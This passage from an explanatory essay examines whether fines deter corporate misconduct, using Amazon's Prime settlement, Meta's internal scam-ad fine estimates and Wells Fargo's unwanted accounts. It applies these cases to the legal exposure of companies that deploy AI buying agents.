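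| October 2026 to April 2027 | People who used at most 20 benefits | Automatically | $51, with a possible further $149 |

By September 2026, Amazon had issued more than $845 million in payments, according to the FTC. The agency doesn't say how many people that covers, but each payment was at most $51, so there must be at least 16.5 million. The FTC had estimated that 35 million people were affected.

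The FTC announced the original settlement as "full relief" for these customers, but someone who had paid $139 for an unwanted year could get back only $51. The revised order raises the limit to $200. According to Lake's *Amazon is cutting checks to millions of customers*, the extra money will go only to people who accepted an earlier payment, and only if accepted payments fall short of a set threshold by February 2027.

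Counting accepted payments is better than counting issued ones, because payments expire if they aren't accepted within 60 days. If 70% of recipients accepted, roughly the share who cash the FTC's refund checks, customers accepted only about $590 million of the $845 million.

Under the original order, Amazon got back any money left in the fund, but it had to pay out at least $1 billion. Apple's settlement had also set a minimum. If payments fell short, Amazon had to add groups of customers, starting with those who had used four benefits, until it reached the minimum. An obscure claims page could therefore have saved Amazon at most $500 million, and the FTC had to approve the page.

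### Did Amazon pay more than it gained?

Del Rey (2025), in *Why Amazon actually got off easy*, calculated that Amazon's $2.5 billion settlement equaled about 13 days of its profit and less than two days of its sales. A penalty of 6% of turnover, as in the EU's proposed act, would equal about 22 days of sales. Amazon could easily afford the settlement, but these comparisons don't show whether it made more from the conduct than it paid to settle, because most of its profit did not come from unwanted memberships.

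No public source gives the revenue from those memberships, but the settlement implies a break-even point. Spread over 35 million people, it comes to about $71 each ($43 in refunds and $29 in penalty, after rounding), or slightly less than five months of fees at $14.99 a month. If the average person affected paid for less time than that before noticing, Amazon paid more than it had collected. If they paid for a full year at $139, Amazon collected almost $4.9 billion and kept about half.

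Several things could shift the answer:

- Some people cancelled during a free trial and paid nothing, which lowers Amazon's gain.
- Prime members spend more on Amazon than other customers, according to the FTC, so an unwanted membership may have brought in more than the fee.
- An expert witness for the FTC put the number affected at 40 million, FindLaw reports. This would reduce the cost per person to $62.50.
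- The refunds cover June 2019 to June 2025, but the FTC maintained that the sign-up pages had broken the law since 2014.

The calculation also treats the settlement as certain, which it wasn't when executives made their decisions. Only two earlier ROSCA cases had brought the FTC a civil penalty. If executives in 2018 had thought there was a one-in-three chance of paying $71 per person, the expected cost would have been about $24, or a little over a month and a half of fees. They would also have expected to pay years later. At a 10% annual return, a company that owes a dollar in seven years needs to set aside only 51 cents today.

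On these figures, the settlement may well have taken away what Amazon gained, but it probably wasn't large enough to make the conduct look unprofitable in advance.

### Meta's estimate of its own fines

Companies rarely write down a comparison of revenue and expected penalties, but Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, appears to have done so. In November 2025, the Reuters journalist Jeff Horwitz reported on internal Meta documents about scam advertising. A document from November 2024 put Meta's revenue from the scam ads with the most legal risk, such as those impersonating a brand or a celebrity, at $3.5 billion every six months. Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion. According to the same document, the revenue almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement with regulators.

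At that rate, Meta would earn back a $1 billion fine in about 52 days. According to the same document, Meta's leaders decided to act only when regulators were about to, rather than voluntarily check advertisers more thoroughly.

Under a February 2025 document, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers couldn't take measures that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue, or about $135 million in the first half of the year. In the model's terms, this caps spending on prevention regardless of how much harm the next dollar would prevent.

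Meta banned advertisers only if its software estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud. It charged other suspicious advertisers higher prices, which presumably discouraged some scammers, but Meta kept the money from those who paid.

Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the documents gave a selective and distorted view. He said the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and wasn't a hard limit, and he disputed that Meta acted only when regulators forced it to. An internal estimate put scams and banned goods at about 10% of Meta's 2024 revenue, but Stone said it was rough and too broad because it included many legitimate ads. He added that users' reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months. That fall is hard to explain if Meta did nothing, though scams may not have fallen by as much as reports did.

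Advertising fraud is only an analogy for a buying agent's mistakes. The scammer deceives the victim and takes her money, while Meta is paid for showing the ad, whether or not anyone falls for it. Meta hasn't accepted an instruction from the victim or spent money on her behalf. The $3.5 billion also comes from ads that Meta's systems classified as risky but nobody had proved fraudulent. The documents are useful because they show managers at a large company comparing expected fines with revenue, as offenders do in Becker's model.

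### Wells Fargo's unwanted accounts

Wells Fargo paid penalties hundreds of times larger than its direct income from the misconduct. The bank had set high sales targets for its branch staff, who could lose their jobs for missing them. Thousands of employees responded by opening accounts that customers hadn't requested. In 2016, the bank's analysis found about 1.5 million deposit accounts and 565,000 credit card applications that customers may not have authorized. A wider review in 2017 raised the total to as many as 3.5 million accounts.

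Most of these accounts earned the bank nothing, because the customer never used them. Wells Fargo had refunded $2.6 million in fees by September 2016 and a total of about $6 million after the wider review. In September 2016, it agreed to pay $185 million in penalties to two federal regulators and the city and county of Los Angeles. In February 2020, it paid another $3 billion to settle criminal and civil investigations by the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Together, these payments were about 500 times the fees it refunded.

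Wells Fargo let the practice continue for years despite gaining so little in fees, partly because fees weren't the main benefit. The bank regularly told investors how many products the average customer held, and the unwanted accounts inflated that number. Employees also had their own incentive, because a banker who opened a fake account kept her job, whatever the account earned for the bank. A deployer could have the same problem if it rewarded a team for completed orders, even if it earned no commission on them.

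Five days after the 2016 penalty, Wells Fargo announced that it would abolish the sales targets. This is among the clearest changes in conduct in these cases, but the size of the penalty can hardly explain it, since $185 million was about three days' profit for the bank. The scandal did the bank more harm. Customers opened 44% fewer checking accounts in October 2016 than a year earlier, and the chief executive, John Stumpf, resigned that month after hostile hearings in Congress.

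The $3 billion came more than three years after Wells Fargo dropped the targets, so it can't have caused their removal, although it may have warned other banks. In February 2018, between those two events, the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its existing size until it improved its management and controls. The limit lasted until June 2025. Unlike a fine, which stays the same however slowly a company reforms, the limit made Wells Fargo lose more business with each month of delay.

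### When the FTC can demand money

Amazon's penalty over Prime depended on ROSCA. Where no such law applies, the FTC has had much less power to demand money since the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*. The case concerned Scott Tucker, whose payday-lending companies had misled borrowers about the cost of their loans. A lower court had ordered him to pay $1.27 billion under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act. The justices unanimously overturned that order because the section mentions only injunctions.

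The FTC used Section 13(b) to sue Amazon over children's purchases. If it brought the same lawsuit today, it could ask the court to stop the practice but not to refund the parents. To get refunds, it would have to go through its administrative process and then prove dishonesty in court.

Congress treats a breach of ROSCA like a breach of an FTC rule, so the agency could seek both refunds and penalties from Amazon without an earlier order. But ROSCA applies to few of the mistakes a buying agent makes, because the relevant provision covers sales in which the seller treats the customer's silence as acceptance. A one-time purchase of $160 shoes against a $100 limit doesn't qualify. The deployer's own subscription does if it renews automatically. A supermarket's agent that announces it will order the usual groceries tonight unless the user objects might be covered too, because the supermarket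 would be treating her silence as a yes. The argument is harder to make against an independent agent, since the seller must be the one treating silence as acceptance.

Suppose the deployer of the grocery agent returns only its commission when users get refunds, and earns $57,000 a month from errors. Over 30 months, about as long as Amazon took to fix its password prompts, it collects $1.7 million. The FTC then proves the practice is unfair and gets an order against it. If the agency can't also prove dishonesty, the deployer keeps the money.

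After the order, the maximum penalty is about $53,000 per violation, according to Inside Retail's *Amazon anti-trust trial begins over ‘duping’ Prime members*. At that rate, the theoretical maximum for 20,000 errors in a month would be more than $1 billion. The law therefore gives a deployer very little financial reason to prevent errors until the first order, and a very strong reason after it.

A deployer that knows about the earlier cases isn't necessarily liable for a penalty, because only decisions from the FTC's own litigated administrative proceedings count. The decision on children's purchases came from a federal court, and Epic's order came from a settlement.

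Companies sometimes have to pay for a first offence, however. Epic agreed to pay $245 million for refunds after the *AMG* decision, presumably because fighting the FTC could have cost it more. States can also sue under their own laws. California, for example, allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation for unfair business practices, even without an earlier order, so 20,000 errors could bring penalties of up to $50 million. Whether a deployer faces such a penalty depends on where its users live and which attorneys general decide to pursue the case.

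### Making executives pay

A penalty on the company may not affect the managers who made the decision, especially if they received bonuses for growth and have since left. The FTC sued three Amazon executives alongside the company. To hold an executive liable, the FTC has to show that the executive took part in the unlawful practice or had the authority to control it. It also has to show that they knew about the deception, were recklessly indifferent to it, or suspected fraud and avoided learning the truth.

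Chun ruled before the trial that Lindsay and Jamil Ghani, a vice president in charge of Prime, would be personally liable if the jury found that Amazon had broken the law. Both had received reports about the problems. Chun rejected their argument that many teams shared control of Prime. He left Grandinetti's liability to the jury because it was less clear. Grandinetti had direct authority over Prime only from 2021, and about 30,000 people worked under him.

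None of the executives paid anything. Lindsay and Ghani must comply with the order for three years, according to Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025). The ruling may still have influenced the settlement, which came eight days later, but Amazon had other reasons to settle, including avoiding the bad publicity of a trial.

Wells Fargo's executives lost money. Stumpf gave up or returned about $69 million in pay, and in 2020 a federal bank regulator fined him $17.5 million and banned him from banking for life. Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the branches, later paid a $17 million fine and pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination, for which a court sentenced her to three years' probation.

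For a buying agent, personal liability would be easiest to justify for a manager who reads that the agent often exceeds users' price limits and rejects an affordable fix to protect sales. It would be much harder to justify for an engineer who chose a model that later proved unreliable. Personal liability could also make managers reluctant to ask for error reports, though the rule about avoiding the truth is meant to prevent that.

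### Do large penalties discourage useful products?

Amazon argued that ROSCA was too vague to enforce and that no court had explained what counted as a "simple" way to cancel. Chun answered that the law used familiar terms and that some vagueness is unavoidable. Amazon had called the statute clear earlier in the case.

The complaint is stronger when penalties are very large. A company that can't tell exactly what is legal will avoid anything close to a violation if one could cost $53,000 per customer, about 190 times the penalty needed in the grocery example. The deployer of a buying agent might make the agent ask the user about every carton of milk, or might not release it. Courts have to consider a company's ability to pay, but a start-up's investors may not want to rely on that.

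There is little sign that this happened to Prime. Amazon simplified cancellation in March 2023, and more than two years later its quarterly subscription revenue was more than $12 billion, up 12% from a year earlier, according to PBS. That total includes music and e-book subscriptions, and revenue might have grown faster if Amazon had kept the old cancellation pages. But Prime survived, because the legal objection was to how Amazon sold it, not to the product itself.

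Most buying agents' errors can't be eliminated by redesigning a page, so a heavy penalty for every error would punish careful deployers along with careless ones. Most FTC penalties depend on what the company knew, which gives careful deployers some protection.

The drawback of this protection is that a deployer takes a legal risk when it checks its agent's orders for errors, because the checks create a record of what it knew. Amazon's surveys of accidental Prime members helped the FTC build its case, and another company's lawyers might conclude that it is safer not to run such surveys.
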